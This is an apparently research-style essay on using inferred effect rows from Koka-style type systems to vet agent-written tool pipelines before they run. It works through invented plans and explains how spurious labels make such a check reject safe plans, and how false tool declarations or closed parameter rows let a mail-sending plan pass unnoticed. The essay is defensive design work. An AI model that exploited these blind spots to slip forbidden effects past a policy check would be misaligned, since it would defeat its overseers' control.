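# How inferred effect rows lose precision as agent tool pipelines grow

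## Effect rows as a bound on what a tool pipeline may do

An effect system is the part of a programming language's type system that records what code may do besides return a value, such as write a file, send a message or fail with an error. An effect row is the list of these side effects in a function's type, and a compiler can usually infer it from the code without annotations from the programmer. Language designers developed rows for ordinary software, but rows may also be useful for AI agents (language models that act through software tools). Some agents write short programs that run several tools in turn, and a compiler could list what such a program may do before it runs. However, the list can include effects the program will never have, and a longer program has more places where this can happen.

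### Side effects, labels and rows

Most type systems leave out side effects. In the language ML, a function of type `int → int` takes an integer and returns one, but it may also read the disk, throw an exception or run forever without its type showing this. *Koka* (Leijen, 2014) presents a research language of the same name that includes effects in function types. A Koka function that squares an integer has the type `int → total int`, where "total" means it has no effects. Adding a print statement to its body is enough to change the inferred type to `int → io int`.

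An effect label names one kind of side effect. Koka uses exn for throwing an exception and div for possibly never finishing, and a function that may do both has the row ⟨exn, div⟩. That row is closed, so it lists every label the function is permitted. An open row, such as ⟨exn, div | μ⟩, ends in a variable that can stand for further labels.

Open rows exist because some functions take other functions as arguments. The standard example is `map`, which applies a given function to every item in a list. Whoever writes `map` cannot know whether that function will print, throw or have no effects, so the type gives the argument and `map` the same effect variable, μ. In *Effect typing*, Lindley (2022) adds the rule that a row has at most one such variable, and remarks that closed rows are uncommon in languages of this kind.

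A safety check needs a closed row, which is the uncommon kind. As long as a row ends in μ, someone could fill the variable with a label for sending mail, so an open row rules nothing out. Leijen notes that in Koka, the only way to enforce the absence of an effect is to write out a closed row of the allowed effects. This is less of an obstacle for a finished program than for a library function like `map`, because once the program supplies every function argument, μ no longer depends on anything outside the program and the compiler can close the row.

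### Why a sound row is an upper bound

A row is sound if it lists every effect that can occur. Leijen proves that if exn is absent from an expression's row, evaluating the expression either runs forever or produces a value, and never ends in an unhandled exception. There is no matching theorem for the case where exn is present. For example, a function that throws only on negative numbers has exn in its type even when the program calls it with 7.

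Koka's treatment of termination is also one-sided. Its compiler leaves div off a recursive function if it can verify that each recursive call works on a smaller piece of data (or, for potentially infinite data, keeps producing output). It assigns div to other recursive functions, including some that always stop. Leijen describes the analysis as limited and "syntactically fragile", but prefers it because its rules are predictable. Assigning div unnecessarily doesn't make the analysis unsound because, in his words, "we can always soundly assume more effects".

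Some notation makes the relation exact. For a program p, let E(p) be the set of labels for effects that at least one execution of p can produce, and let R(p) be the set of labels in its inferred row. Then

- soundness is the condition E(p) ⊆ R(p);
- a spurious effect is a label in R(p) that is not in E(p);
- the row is more precise the fewer spurious effects it contains.

Soundness is easy to achieve without precision. A compiler that gave every program a row containing every label would be sound, but its rows would be useless because they wouldn't rule out any effects.

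E(p) covers all executions, so a label is spurious only if no day, input or tool result would make the program perform that effect. The row of a program that sends mail only on Fridays should list mail, even though its runs on other days send none.

### Programs that agents write

In the older way of using tools, an agent makes one call, reads the result and then decides on the next call. No plan exists beyond the current step, so a compiler has nothing to analyse. Two large developers now offer an alternative. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* documents a mode in which Claude writes Python, with loops and branches, that calls tools as functions. In one example, a single script runs a budget check on 20 employees, which would otherwise take 20 separate trips through the model. Another script looks up a file's size and then calls either a tool that reads the whole file or one that summarises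 it. A sound effect row for that script has to include both tools, even though each run uses only one.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes the same idea with JavaScript. A tool pipeline is a program like this, which runs several tool calls and passes results from one to the next.

There are practical reasons to expect longer pipelines. Anthropic reports that on two web research benchmarks, the programmatic mode raised performance by an average of 11 percent and used 24 percent fewer input tokens. On a customer-service style benchmark where each turn needs only one or two calls, scores did not change and costs rose by about 8 percent. These are the company's own measurements, but they are consistent with how the mode works. It saves tokens by skipping trips through the model, so it helps on tasks with many calls, which are also the tasks where an effect row must cover the most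 calls.

OpenAI's guidance recommends calling tools directly, rather than from a program, by default for writes and for actions that need approval, to keep a clear authorization boundary. But OpenAI also lets programs call a shell, a code interpreter and a tool that applies patches to files. A row check could in principle sort these cases automatically, letting a program run without approval when its row contains nothing sensitive. Python and JavaScript have no effect rows, so the check would need a separate analyser or a different language. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) use a different language and type-check agent code before it runs.

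### A tool catalogue, a policy and three plans

A small invented example shows the check both working and failing. An agent maintains a software repository and has six tools, each with a declared effect row.

| Tool | What it does | Declared row |
|---|---|---|
| `read_repo` | reads files from the repository | ⟨repo.read⟩ |
| `fetch_page` | downloads a web page | ⟨web.get⟩ |
| `write_report` | saves a report | ⟨report.write⟩ |
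| `send_mail` | sends an e-mail | ⟨mail.send⟩ |
| `delete_file` | deletes a file | ⟨file.delete⟩ |
| `shell` | runs any command it receives as text | all five labels |

The last row cannot be shorter and still be accurate, because the declaration has to cover every command the shell might be given. Depending on its text, a command can read the repository, download a page, write a report, send mail or delete files.

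The policy forbids mail.send and file.delete. The check computes a plan's row before the plan runs, and accepts the plan only if the row contains neither label. In the simplest version, a plan's row is the union of the rows of the tools it calls. Koka's inference reaches a similar result by making the steps' rows equal.

Plan A compares the code with a published list of security advisories:

```
page = fetch_page(advisories)
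code = read_repo("billing")
write_report(page, code)
```

Plan B sends the code to someone outside:

```
code = read_repo("billing")
send_mail(auditor, code)
```

Plan C is plan A with one more line, a command that prints today's date:

```
page = fetch_page(advisories)
code = read_repo("billing")
write_report(page, code)
shell("date")
```

| Plan | Inferred row | Effects that can occur | Verdict |
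|---|---|---|---|
| A | web.get, repo.read, report.write | the same three | accept |
| B | repo.read, mail.send | the same two | reject |
| C | all five labels | web.get, repo.read, report.write | reject |

The check gets plans A and B right. Plan C can do exactly what plan A can do, as far as these labels go, but the check rejects it because `shell` adds mail.send and file.delete to the row. Replacing `date` with a command that wipes the repository would not change the row, so someone reading only the row could not tell the two plans apart.

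### False alarms and misses

Here, a plan is safe if no execution of it can produce a forbidden effect, and dangerous otherwise. This definition leaves out harm that the labels do not name, such as a secret copied into a web address. The check can err by rejecting a safe plan (a false alarm), as it does with plan C, or by accepting a dangerous one (a miss).

Because the check is sound, its only possible errors are false alarms, so none of the three plans is a miss. If a plan p can produce mail.send, then mail.send is in E(p) and therefore in R(p), which contains E(p), so the check finds the label and rejects the plan.

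Errors that look harmless may still be a problem for the people who have to use the check. The blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard through which agents find and call tools, describes a split among the protocol's users over safety prompts. Developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, while companies want more labelling than the standard offers. The developers would probably soon switch off a check that rejected every plan containing a shell command, and it would then miss every violation.

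### What the check takes on trust

The argument that misses cannot occur assumes that each tool's declared row covers everything its code does, and that a plan can affect the world only through declared tools. Suppose the code behind `fetch_page` also mails a copy of every request to the tool's vendor. Because the declared row omits this effect, correct inference still gives Plan A its three-label row, the check accepts the plan, and running it sends mail.

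False declarations are easy to make in current tool ecosystems. A tool in the Model Context Protocol can carry four yes-or-no annotations: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside a closed domain. The specification treats all four as hints and requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server, because a tool marked read-only can still delete files. The blog post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one, and recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee. By that standard, a declared row has to be a contract. Blocking the process that runs `fetch_page` from reaching any mail server would make its row accurate about email, whatever the code contains.

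Under the protocol, a client should assume that a tool without annotations makes destructive changes and reaches the outside world. In the example, such a tool gets the same row as `shell`. This assumption keeps the check sound but makes it less precise, and the post reports that many servers ship without annotations.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often tool descriptions and code disagree. They collected 19,200 pairs of description and implementation from 2,214 servers. For each pair, they asked a language model once whether the two were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent, and used a further prompt to settle conflicts. They found that 9.93 percent of the pairs, about 1,900 tools, did not match. Their test for undeclared side effects checks that a tool's actual effects are a subset of its claimed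 ones, which is the same condition a row check needs. In their example, a weather lookup also stores the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

The 9.93 percent comes from a model's judgement of prose descriptions, which are often vague about effects, so it should not be read as the rate at which declared rows would be false. Most of the mismatches concern what a tool is for, chiefly descriptions that promise more than the code delivers. In an effect row, such an overclaim would be a spurious label. For example, a file search that advertises cloud storage but searches only the local disk would have a label for cloud access that it never uses. That label can cause a false alarm but not a miss. Only omissions threaten soundness, and the study's omissions include some cases that it classifies under functionality, such as a local file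 search that also queries cloud storage without disclosing it.

Whether every effect passes through a declared tool depends on the runtime. OpenAI runs each generated program in a fresh, isolated environment with no direct network access, no general-purpose file system and no way to start other processes, so the program can reach external systems only through the tools enabled in the request. Tan and colleagues make an equivalent assumption, which they call complete host mediation, and Odersky and colleagues call theirs capability completeness. The rest of the example assumes that the six declarations are true and that every effect passes through a declared tool.

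### What it means to lose precision

If the declarations are true, the remaining question is how far R(p) exceeds E(p), and how that changes as a plan gets longer. An extra step can add labels to the row but can't remove any unless something in the program intercepts an effect. An inferred row loses precision when it grows faster than the behaviour it bounds. Appending `send_mail` to plan A adds mail.send to both the row and the plan's behaviour, so the check correctly rejects the plan. Appending `shell("date")` adds two labels to the row but none to the behaviour, so the row becomes less precise.

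The verdict depends on which labels are spurious as well as how many there are. A spurious web.get would not change the verdict, because the policy allows web.get. Plan C's two spurious labels are the two that the policy forbids. Plan A was acceptable because its row omitted both, which a row with all five labels cannot do. Such a row fits every program that could be written with the six tools, so it gives no reason to accept any of them. Adding steps to a plan cannot change a row that already has all five labels.

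Rows can stay precise in sizeable programs. Leijen reports that in a complete text processor written in Koka, almost every function was inferred to be total, and only a handful of driver functions, such as those that read input files, had side effects. This is encouraging for effect inference in general but less so for agents, because a text processor does nearly all its work in pure computation, while a tool pipeline consists largely of calls that interact with the outside world. Even in a tool pipeline, length alone does not make a row less precise. A plan that calls `read_repo` a hundred times has the exact row ⟨repo.read⟩. The row loses precision when a step adds labels for effects it can never produce where the plan uses it.

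## How inference combines the rows of successive steps

Koka has no operation that adds one row to another. Inference makes the steps' rows equal instead. For plans A, B and C, this gives the same result as a union, but the method still matters because it determines which labels enter the inferred bound, the row that inference assigns to a whole pipeline.

### Which rows count as equal

In Leijen's system, two rows are equal if swapping neighbouring labels turns one into the other, so ⟨exn, div⟩ equals ⟨div, exn⟩. Only different labels can swap, and no rule removes a repeated label, so ⟨exn, exn⟩ and ⟨exn⟩ are different rows. A function that can throw in two places has no more kinds of effect than one that can throw in one, but Leijen allows repeats because they make equations between rows easier to solve.

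### One row for the function, its argument and the call

Koka's typing rules give every expression both a type and a row, written e : τ | ε. A function type, τ₁ → ε τ₂, also contains a row for the effects of calling the function. The rule for applying a function e₁ to an argument e₂ is:

- if e₁ has type τ₂ → ε τ and row ε,
- and e₂ has type τ₂ and row ε,
- then e₁(e₂) has type τ and row ε.

So computing the function, computing the argument and making the call must all have the same row. This looks too strict, because in `fetch_page(advisories)`, looking up the variable `advisories` has no effect, while the call downloads a page.

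Many effect systems solve this with subeffecting, a rule that lets code with a smaller row be used where a larger one is expected. Koka's core rules have no equivalent, but the rule for variables lets the compiler choose any row, so it can choose ⟨web.get⟩ for `advisories`. The rule for defining a function also allows any row, because a function's effects occur only when it is called. Built-in operations have open rows. For example, throwing an exception has the row ⟨exn | ε⟩, where ε can be any further effects.

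The same rule covers sequences, because Koka treats "run e₁, call the result x, then run e₂" as shorthand for applying the function λx. e₂ to e₁. Each step must therefore have the same row as everything that follows it.

### Unifying two open rows

Row unification is the inference step that makes two rows equal by filling in their variables. The algorithm comes from Leijen (2005), in *Extensible records with scoped labels*, where it applied to records (data structures with named fields). Koka uses it for effects with almost no changes. It takes the first label of one row and searches the other row for it, with three possible outcomes:

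- If the label is there, swaps bring it to the front.
- If the search reaches a variable at the end of the row, the algorithm fills the variable with the missing label and a new variable.
- If the search reaches the end of a closed row, unification fails and the program has a type error.

The algorithm then removes the label from both rows and repeats the process with what remains.

In plan A, suppose `fetch_page` has the open row ⟨web.get | μ₁⟩ and `read_repo` has ⟨repo.read | μ₂⟩. Unification proceeds as follows:

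1. The algorithm searches for web.get in ⟨repo.read | μ₂⟩. It passes repo.read, reaches μ₂ and sets μ₂ to ⟨web.get | μ₃⟩.
2. The row of `read_repo` is now ⟨repo.read, web.get | μ₃⟩, and a swap brings web.get to the front.
3. After removing web.get from both rows, the algorithm has to make μ₁ equal to ⟨repo.read | μ₃⟩, so it gives μ₁ that value.
4. Both rows are now ⟨web.get, repo.read | μ₃⟩.

Adding `write_report` in the same way gives ⟨web.get, repo.read, report.write | μ₄⟩. The compiler can then close the row, leaving the three labels listed for plan A. *Row Effects*, a chapter of an online programming book, works through a similar case. A function performs one operation labelled io and another labelled writer, inference merges the labels into ⟨io, writer | β⟩, and a final step removes β.

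A second call to the same tool adds nothing to the row. When the algorithm unifies ⟨repo.read | μ₁⟩ with ⟨repo.read | μ₂⟩, it finds the label immediately and only has to make μ₁ and μ₂ equal.

Some pairs of rows cannot be made equal. For example, ⟨web.get | μ⟩ and ⟨repo.read | μ⟩ end in the same variable, so the left row has one more web.get than the right whatever μ stands for. Without a safeguard, the algorithm would keep adding labels to both rows forever. Leijen notes that TREX, an earlier record system, failed to terminate on the equivalent record program. His version checks for a shared variable and reports a type error.

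### Two function arguments with different effects

Functions that take other functions are a harder test of the equal-row rule. Leijen's example calls its two arguments and then throws an exception:

```
function foo(f, g) { f(); g(); error("hi") }
```

The three calls must share a row, and `error` contributes exn, so Koka infers this type:

```
foo : ∀μ. (() → ⟨exn | μ⟩ (), () → ⟨exn | μ⟩ ()) → ⟨exn | μ⟩ ()
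```

The symbol ∀μ means that μ can stand for different effects at each use of `foo`, and is a value that carries no information.

This type can accept arguments with different effects because unification extends their open rows until they match. Suppose a program calls `foo` with an f that may throw and a g that may run forever. Their rows are ⟨exn | μ₁⟩ and ⟨div | μ₂⟩. Unification sets μ₁ to ⟨div | μ₃⟩ and μ₂ to ⟨exn | μ₃⟩, so both rows become ⟨exn, div | μ₃⟩, which is also the row of the call `foo(f, g)`.

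The result is right for the call as a whole, which can both throw and run forever. In this call, f's type includes div, although nothing in f's definition requires it. That does not affect the inferred bound here, because g adds div anyway.

### Why Koka does not use unions or subeffecting

A more direct type for `foo` would give the call the row μ₁ ∪ μ₂ ∪ exn, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the separate effects of f and g. Leijen considered this and rejected it, because inference would then have to solve equations such as μ₁ ∪ μ₂ = μ₃ ∪ μ₄, which have no unique solution. Even if the right-hand side contains exactly web.get and repo.read, each label could belong to μ₁, to μ₂ or to both, which makes nine solutions. The compiler would have no grounds for choosing one, so the equation would have to stay in the type. (Some newer languages accept this and solve the equations with Boolean algebra.)

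Tate and Leijen had already tried subeffecting in a prototype language called Fox (*Convenient Explicit Effects using Type Inference with Subeffects*, 2010). Fox ordered its effects from total at the bottom to io at the top. Partial, for code that may throw, and divergent, for code that may not finish, were just above total, and pure was above both. To combine two steps, the compiler chose the lowest effect that covered both, so a partial step followed by a divergent one was pure.

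In a system of this kind, the type of `foo` needs three variables and three constraints:

```
∀μ₁ μ₂ μ₃. (μ₁ ≤ μ₃, μ₂ ≤ μ₃, ⟨exn⟩ ≤ μ₃) ⇒ (() → μ₁ (), () → μ₂ ()) → μ₃ ()
```

Leijen gives two reasons for abandoning the design. The constraints often became quite complex in practice, and combining subtyping with polymorphism can make type inference undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. The first reason is stronger because it comes from using the system. Tate and Leijen claimed a sound and complete inference algorithm for Fox, so undecidability seems to be a risk of the general approach rather than a problem they encountered.

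The fixed order also became unwieldy because Fox needed four versions of each memory effect to record whether a function that uses memory might also throw or fail to finish. A row can express the same thing by listing exn or div next to the memory effect.

In *Explicit effect subtyping* (2020), Karachalias, Pretnar and colleagues chose subtyping over rows for a later system because they did not want to give both branches of a conditional the same row, though they described row-based designs as "likely simpler".

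### Repeated labels and unique answers

An equation containing a row variable can have more than one solution. If rows were sets, μ in ⟨exn | μ⟩ = ⟨exn⟩ could be either empty or ⟨exn⟩, since adding exn to a set that already contains it changes nothing. If repeated labels count, μ has to be empty, because otherwise the left side would have more labels than the right.

This problem first appeared in research on records. Leijen describes a conditional with two branches, one returning the record r extended with a field x, the other returning a record whose only field is x. If the new x overwrites any existing one, r may or may not have had an x, so the program has two possible types and inference has no basis for choosing between them. Mitchell Wand's original record system was incomplete for this reason. Leijen's records keep any existing x alongside the new one, so r must have been empty.

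Other designers kept rows as sets and added features to recover unique answers. One approach adds constraints that require a row to lack a certain label, and another flags each label as present or absent. Leijen avoided both because they complicate the types, but he concedes that flags can forbid one particular effect without the closed list that Koka needs. Lindley and Cheney used flags this way to keep arbitrary side effects out of database queries. Flags would also suit a policy like the one in the example.

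Repeated labels are rare because repeated calls do not repeat a label. They can arise when a program catches an exception from a step and the recovery code can also throw. The step then has the row ⟨exn, exn | μ⟩, with one exn for the caught exception and one for the exception that may escape. Leijen (2016), in *Type Directed Compilation of Row-typed Algebraic Effects*, reports few uses for repeated labels and no drawbacks. Repeated labels do not affect a safety check, because a policy that forbids mail.send rejects a row whether it contains that label once or twice.

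In return, Leijen gets principal inference. A principal type is a program's most general type, so every other type the rules allow is a special case of it. Leijen proves that Koka's algorithm finds the principal type and row whenever the program has a valid type.

A safety check therefore uses the shortest row that the compiler's rules permit. Every other valid row for the plan comes from filling in the variable at the end of the inferred row, so it contains at least the same labels. Any spurious effects in the inferred row come from the typing rules or the tools' declarations, and processing the steps in a different order would not remove them.

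### Closing and reopening the rows of named functions

Open rows are convenient for the compiler but awkward to read. The identity function, which returns its argument unchanged, has the principal type ∀α μ. α → μ α, with a variable for effects that it never has. An empty row would match what most programmers expect but cause trouble in the application rule, which requires the function and its argument to have equal rows. If the argument may throw, its row is ⟨exn | μ⟩, and no value of μ makes that equal to ⟨⟩.

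Koka avoids this by storing the closed type and opening it on demand. When a program binds a function to a name with `let`, the compiler drops the variable at the end of the function's row if it appears nowhere else in the type. The compiler adds a fresh variable each time the name is used. This is sound because a row may always include more effects than the function has. The variable in the type of `map` stays because it also appears in the type of the function that `map` receives. Leijen shows that closing and reopening types does not change which programs are accepted, and reports that the method worked well in programs of up to 14,000 lines.

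The tools in the example can work the same way. `read_repo` has the closed row ⟨repo.read⟩ in the catalogue, but each call gets ⟨repo.read | μ⟩ with a new μ. The row for one call may pick up labels from neighbouring steps, but these labels do not carry over to other plans that use `read_repo`. If the plan is a named function, the compiler closes its row too, and the check can compare that row with the policy.

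The compiler can't drop the row variable from the type of a function's parameter. It can see the whole body of a named function, so it knows that the dropped variable didn't stand for any particular effects. A parameter stands for a function that the caller will supply, and its row variable is the only record of the effects that function may have. Leijen notes that inference would no longer be principal if the compiler closed parameter types.

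*Sound and Complete Type Inference for Closed Effect Rows* (Ikemori, Cong and colleagues, 2022) shows that the consequences could be worse, using a function that only calls its parameter. If the compiler closed the parameter's row, the outer function would have type (() → μ α) → ⟨⟩ α, and a call to it would have an empty row whatever the argument did. In a tool pipeline, a helper that retries a failed step would have this shape. A plan could pass it a function that calls `send_mail`, and the plan's row would not contain mail.send. The check would accept the plan, which would be a miss.

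The Koka compiler already closed and reopened rows, but nobody had formalised the inference algorithm. Ikemori and colleagues formalise one that stores the types of named functions separately from all other types and reopens only the named functions' types. They prove that it is sound and complete.

They prefer closed rows for readability and speed. The speed comes from how Koka finds a handler, the code that intercepts an effect and determines what happens next. A running Koka program passes functions a list of the handlers available to them. If a function's row is closed, the compiler can determine the list's layout in advance and pick the right handler from a fixed position. If the row is open, the layout depends on the caller, so the program may have to search the list while it runs.

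In the paper's example, one branch of a conditional calls a function that requests a value and the other calls a function that may throw. Unifying the two open rows puts both labels into both rows, so one of the functions has to search for its handler, whichever label comes first. Closing the rows of the named functions avoids the search. Neither reason for closing rows concerns safety, but closed rows are also the ones that a policy check can use.

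Ikemori and colleagues also describe a weakness. Suppose a function receives a parameter f, passes it to a library routine and then calls it. If the routine's annotation allows only functions without effects, f gets a closed, empty row. The call to f then fails to type-check if the surrounding code has effects. Adding the line `let g = f` and calling g instead fixes the problem, because g is a named function and the compiler can reopen its row.

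In about 15,000 lines of Koka's standard libraries, they found only two places that needed such a line. Programs written by a language model could have this problem more often, since experienced Koka programmers presumably wrote most of the libraries. But the problem causes a type error rather than a longer row, and an agent could fix it by adding a name.

### Accumulation and spurious effects

For a plan that is a straight sequence of steps s₁ to sₙ, unification followed by closing gives exactly the union of the steps' rows:

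R(s₁; …; sₙ) = R(s₁) ∪ … ∪ R(sₙ)

The combined row grows only when a step adds a label that no earlier step had. This growth, called accumulation, is not an error. If the plan can reach every step, and every step can produce each effect in its row, then the plan can produce each effect in the combined row, so R(p) = E(p) however long the plan is.

Both conditions can fail. If a step always throws an exception that nothing catches, the steps after it never run, but their labels are still in the row. A step's own row may also list effects that the step cannot produce, as with `shell("date")` in plan C. In a straight sequence, then, every spurious effect comes from an individual step that either has an overly broad declared row or never runs.

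Adding a step can even make a row more precise. If someone appends `send_mail` to plan C, the row still has all five labels, but the plan can now send mail, so file.delete is the only spurious label left. The new plan is more dangerous than plan C even though its row is more accurate, so precision alone is a poor measure of whether a plan is safe.

Accumulated labels and spurious labels look the same in a row. To tell them apart, someone has to check the steps to see whether any execution can produce the effect. The distinction matters because they need different remedies. A better analysis or a narrower tool might remove a spurious mail.send. If the plan does send mail, no sound analysis can remove the label, so the only options are to change the plan or the policy.

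### How quickly a row fills up

Even without any error, accumulation limits what a row can reveal about a long plan, because there are only so many labels. Suppose a catalogue has k tools, each with a single label of its own, and each of n steps calls one of the tools at random. The chance that a given step does not use a given label is 1 − 1/k, so the chance that none of the n steps uses it is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. The expected number of distinct labels in the row is therefore

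k(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ).

For k = 8, the row is nearly full after 20 steps:

| Steps | Expected labels, all equally likely | Expected labels, one tool gets half the calls | Chance of avoiding two forbidden labels, all equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 24% |
| 10 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 6% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 0.3% |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for real agents. Real plans reuse labels, and equal probabilities give the fastest expected growth when steps are independent. Growth is slower in the middle column, where one tool gets half the calls and the other seven share the rest equally. Agents also choose tools for a purpose, so the row of Anthropic's budget script, for example, would probably be no longer for 200 employees than for 20.

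In this model, a policy that forbids two of the eight labels would reject about 94 percent of ten-step plans. None of these rejections is a false alarm, because every rejected plan calls a tool whose effect the policy forbids. But as more plans reach all eight labels, more of them have identical rows and can't be told apart by row. A single call to `shell` fills the row at once instead of gradually.

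## How a step acquires effects it never performs

In the call `foo(f, g)`, unification added the div label to f's type, which was harmless because g could run forever anyway. The same mechanism produces a spurious effect when a program puts two functions together and then runs only one of them. This can happen even if every tool's declared row is exact and the program reaches every step.

### A parameter stored next to `send_mail`

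The helper below builds a list of two tools and then calls one of them directly. In this example, every tool takes one string and returns one string, so both can go in the same list.

```
function audit(f) {
  val tools = [f, send_mail]
  f("billing")
}
```

Nothing reads the list, so a plan that calls `audit(read_repo)` only reads the repository. Its row was derived by hand from Leijen's published rules for Koka, with the usual typing of lists. The function is invented, and the types are not output from the Koka compiler.

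1. f is a parameter, so it has a single type throughout the body. At first this type is an unknown, α.
2. `send_mail` is a named function, so the compiler reopens its row and gives it the type string → ⟨mail.send | μ⟩ string.
3. All elements of a list have the same type. Unification therefore sets α to string → ⟨mail.send | μ⟩ string.
4. The body calls f, and the application rule gives the call the row in f's type, ⟨mail.send | μ⟩. Building the list has no effect, so this is also the row of the whole body.

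The inferred type is:

```
audit : ∀μ. (string → ⟨mail.send | μ⟩ string) → ⟨mail.send | μ⟩ string
```

When the plan calls `audit(read_repo)`, the compiler reopens the row of `read_repo` as ⟨repo.read | μ₁⟩ and unifies it with ⟨mail.send | μ⟩. Both become ⟨mail.send, repo.read | μ₂⟩, which closes to ⟨mail.send, repo.read⟩. The policy forbids mail.send, so the check rejects a plan that can only read files. Even a function with no effects would get the row ⟨mail.send⟩ if a plan passed it to `audit`.

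Koka's inference already finds the most general type its rules allow, so a better algorithm for the same rules would not help. Wrapping f as `function(x) { f(x) }` before storing it in the list doesn't help either. The wrapper's row is the row of its body, which the application rule makes equal to f's row, so the label added to the wrapper's row is also added to f's.

### The same function with subeffecting

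Under subeffecting, the list can have a larger row than the functions in it. Let φ be f's row and ε the row of the list's elements. Storing the two functions produces two constraints, φ ≤ ε and ⟨mail.send⟩ ≤ ε, where ≤ means that every label on the left is also on the right. The call to f still has the row φ, so the type is:

```
audit : ∀φ ε. (φ ≤ ε, ⟨mail.send⟩ ≤ ε) ⇒ (string → φ string) → φ string
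```

The variable ε appears only in the constraints. Whatever φ is, setting ε to φ ∪ {mail.send} satisfies both of them, so the compiler can drop them:

```
audit : ∀φ. (string → φ string) → φ string
```

Now `audit(read_repo)` has the row ⟨repo.read⟩, and the check accepts it. The check still rejects `audit(send_mail)`, because φ is then ⟨mail.send⟩. An equation between f's row and the list's row carries labels both ways, while the constraint φ ≤ ε carries them only from f's row to the list's.

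### Calling a function taken from the list

A small change to the helper brings the false alarm back:

```
function audit_first(f) {
  val tools = [f, send_mail]
  first(tools)("billing")
}
```

This version calls the first element of the list. The list is never empty, so `first` cannot fail. It always returns f, so `audit_first(read_repo)` again only reads the repository. But `first(tools)` has the list's element type, and that type's row ε must include both repo.read and mail.send. Subeffecting and Koka's rules both give the union, ⟨mail.send, repo.read⟩.

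The list type causes this loss. It gives all elements one type and does not record which function is in which position, so no rule for comparing rows can recover f's own row from it. The union would be exact if the position were not known until run time, for example because a model chose a tool from the list.

### Other places where functions share a type

Constructs other than lists also give several functions one type. In each case below, a program combines a function f with `send_mail`, a caller supplies `read_repo` as f, and the program runs only `read_repo`. The last two columns show whether the effect row contains a spurious mail.send.

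| Where the functions meet | What the program calls | Koka's equal rows | Subeffecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| list | f itself | yes | no |
| list | the first element | yes | yes |
| branches of a conditional | f itself | yes | no |
| recursive function | the function it returns | yes | yes |
| mutable variable | its contents, before `send_mail` replaces f | yes | yes |
| record with a type for each field | the field that holds f | no | no |

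Both branches of a conditional must have the same type, so if one returns `f` and the other returns `send_mail`, unification gives `f` the label `mail.send`, as it does in the list. *Deciding not to Decide* (Balik, Jędras and Polesiuk, 2025) gives a more natural example. The function `callLater` stores its argument in a data structure so that the program can run it later. It accepts any argument whose effects are within `IO`, and storing the argument has the effect `DB`.

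```
let callNowOrLater now f =
  if now then f ()
  else callLater f
```

With equal rows, passing f to `callLater` makes f's row equal to IO. The row of `callNowOrLater` then contains IO and DB even if the caller supplies a function with no effects. With constraints, f can have any row α ≤ IO, and the call has the row α ∪ DB, which is just DB for a function with no effects. An agent's script could easily have this shape, for example if it runs a step immediately when a service is available and otherwise queues it.

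Recursive functions lose precision in a way that subeffecting does not repair. In Koka's rule for recursion, a function appears in its own body as a parameter, so all the recursive calls share one type:

```
function keep(f, n) {
  if (n == 0) then f
  else { val other = keep(send_mail, 0); f }
}
```

`keep` always returns f and never uses `other`, but its inner call passes `send_mail` where the outer call passed f. If both calls share one type, the parameter's row must include mail.send, and the result's row must include everything in the parameter's row. A plan that calls `keep(read_repo, 3)` and runs the returned function therefore has mail.send in its row under either system. Giving the inner and outer calls separate types, which is known as polymorphic recursion, would avoid this. Languages that allow it usually require the programmer to write out the type.

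A mutable variable has one type for everything the program ever stores in it. Suppose a program stores f, calls the stored function and then replaces it with `send_mail`:

```
val slot = ref(f)
(!slot)("billing")
slot := send_mail
```

The expression `!slot` reads the variable, which holds only f when the call happens. The type does not record the order of events, so the call's row still includes mail.send. Leijen's formal rules also add div to every read, because a function that reads itself back from memory can run forever without visible recursion. The Koka compiler adds div only where the stored value might be a function that uses the same memory.

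In this case the sharing is necessary for soundness. If each mention of `slot` could have its own row, a program could store `send_mail` under the row ⟨mail.send⟩, then read it back under the row ⟨repo.read⟩ and call it. The plan would send mail with a row that omitted mail.send, which is a miss. Leijen describes the same danger for ordinary types, where a program could store a list of booleans and read it back as a list of integers. Koka prevents this by generalising only expressions that have no effects, so it doesn't generalise the creation of a mutable variable, which is an effect.

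Records avoid the problem if each field has its own type. If a record's `check` field holds f and its `notify` field holds `send_mail`, calling `check` adds only f's effects. A record type that uses a single effect variable for all its fields loses this advantage. Agents often look up tool functions by name in a dictionary, which usually has one type for all its values and so has the same problem as a list.

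### Named functions have a fresh row at each use

The false alarm in `audit` depends on f being a parameter. If a plan contains the same two lines with the tool's name in place of f, Koka's row is exact:

```
val tools = [read_repo, send_mail]
read_repo("billing")
```

The compiler reopens the row of `read_repo` at each mention, so the copy in the list becomes ⟨repo.read, mail.send | μ₁⟩ while the copy in the call stays ⟨repo.read | μ₂⟩. The check accepts these two lines, but rejects the plan if someone moves them into a helper that takes the tool as a parameter. An agent that moves code into reusable functions can therefore make the check reject a plan it had accepted, even though the plan still does the same thing.

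*Polymorphic versus Monomorphic Flow-Insensitive Points-To Analysis for C* (Foster, Fähndrich and Aiken, 2000) reports the same asymmetry in a different kind of analysis. Its example is a function that calls its parameter g twice and also calls a named function f directly. Both calls to g share one type, even when g is f, while the direct call to f gets a fresh one. The analysis also gives each function in a mutually recursive group a single type until the whole group has been analysed.

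To repair `audit` using this rule, the compiler could copy the helper's body into the plan, replacing the parameter with the tool's name, but this would leave more code to analyse. Alternatively, the helper could take two parameters, calling one and storing the other. A plan would then pass `read_repo` twice, and each mention would have its own row. This works, but whoever writes the helper has to know why it needs the second parameter.

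Another repair is to declare that the parameter itself has a polymorphic type:

```
f : ∀μ. string → ⟨repo.read | μ⟩ string
```

Each use of f inside the body can then fill in μ differently, so only the copy in the list gets mail.send. A type with ∀ inside a parameter is called a higher-rank type. But this annotation names repo.read, so `audit` would no longer accept `fetch_page`.

### Inference with constraints

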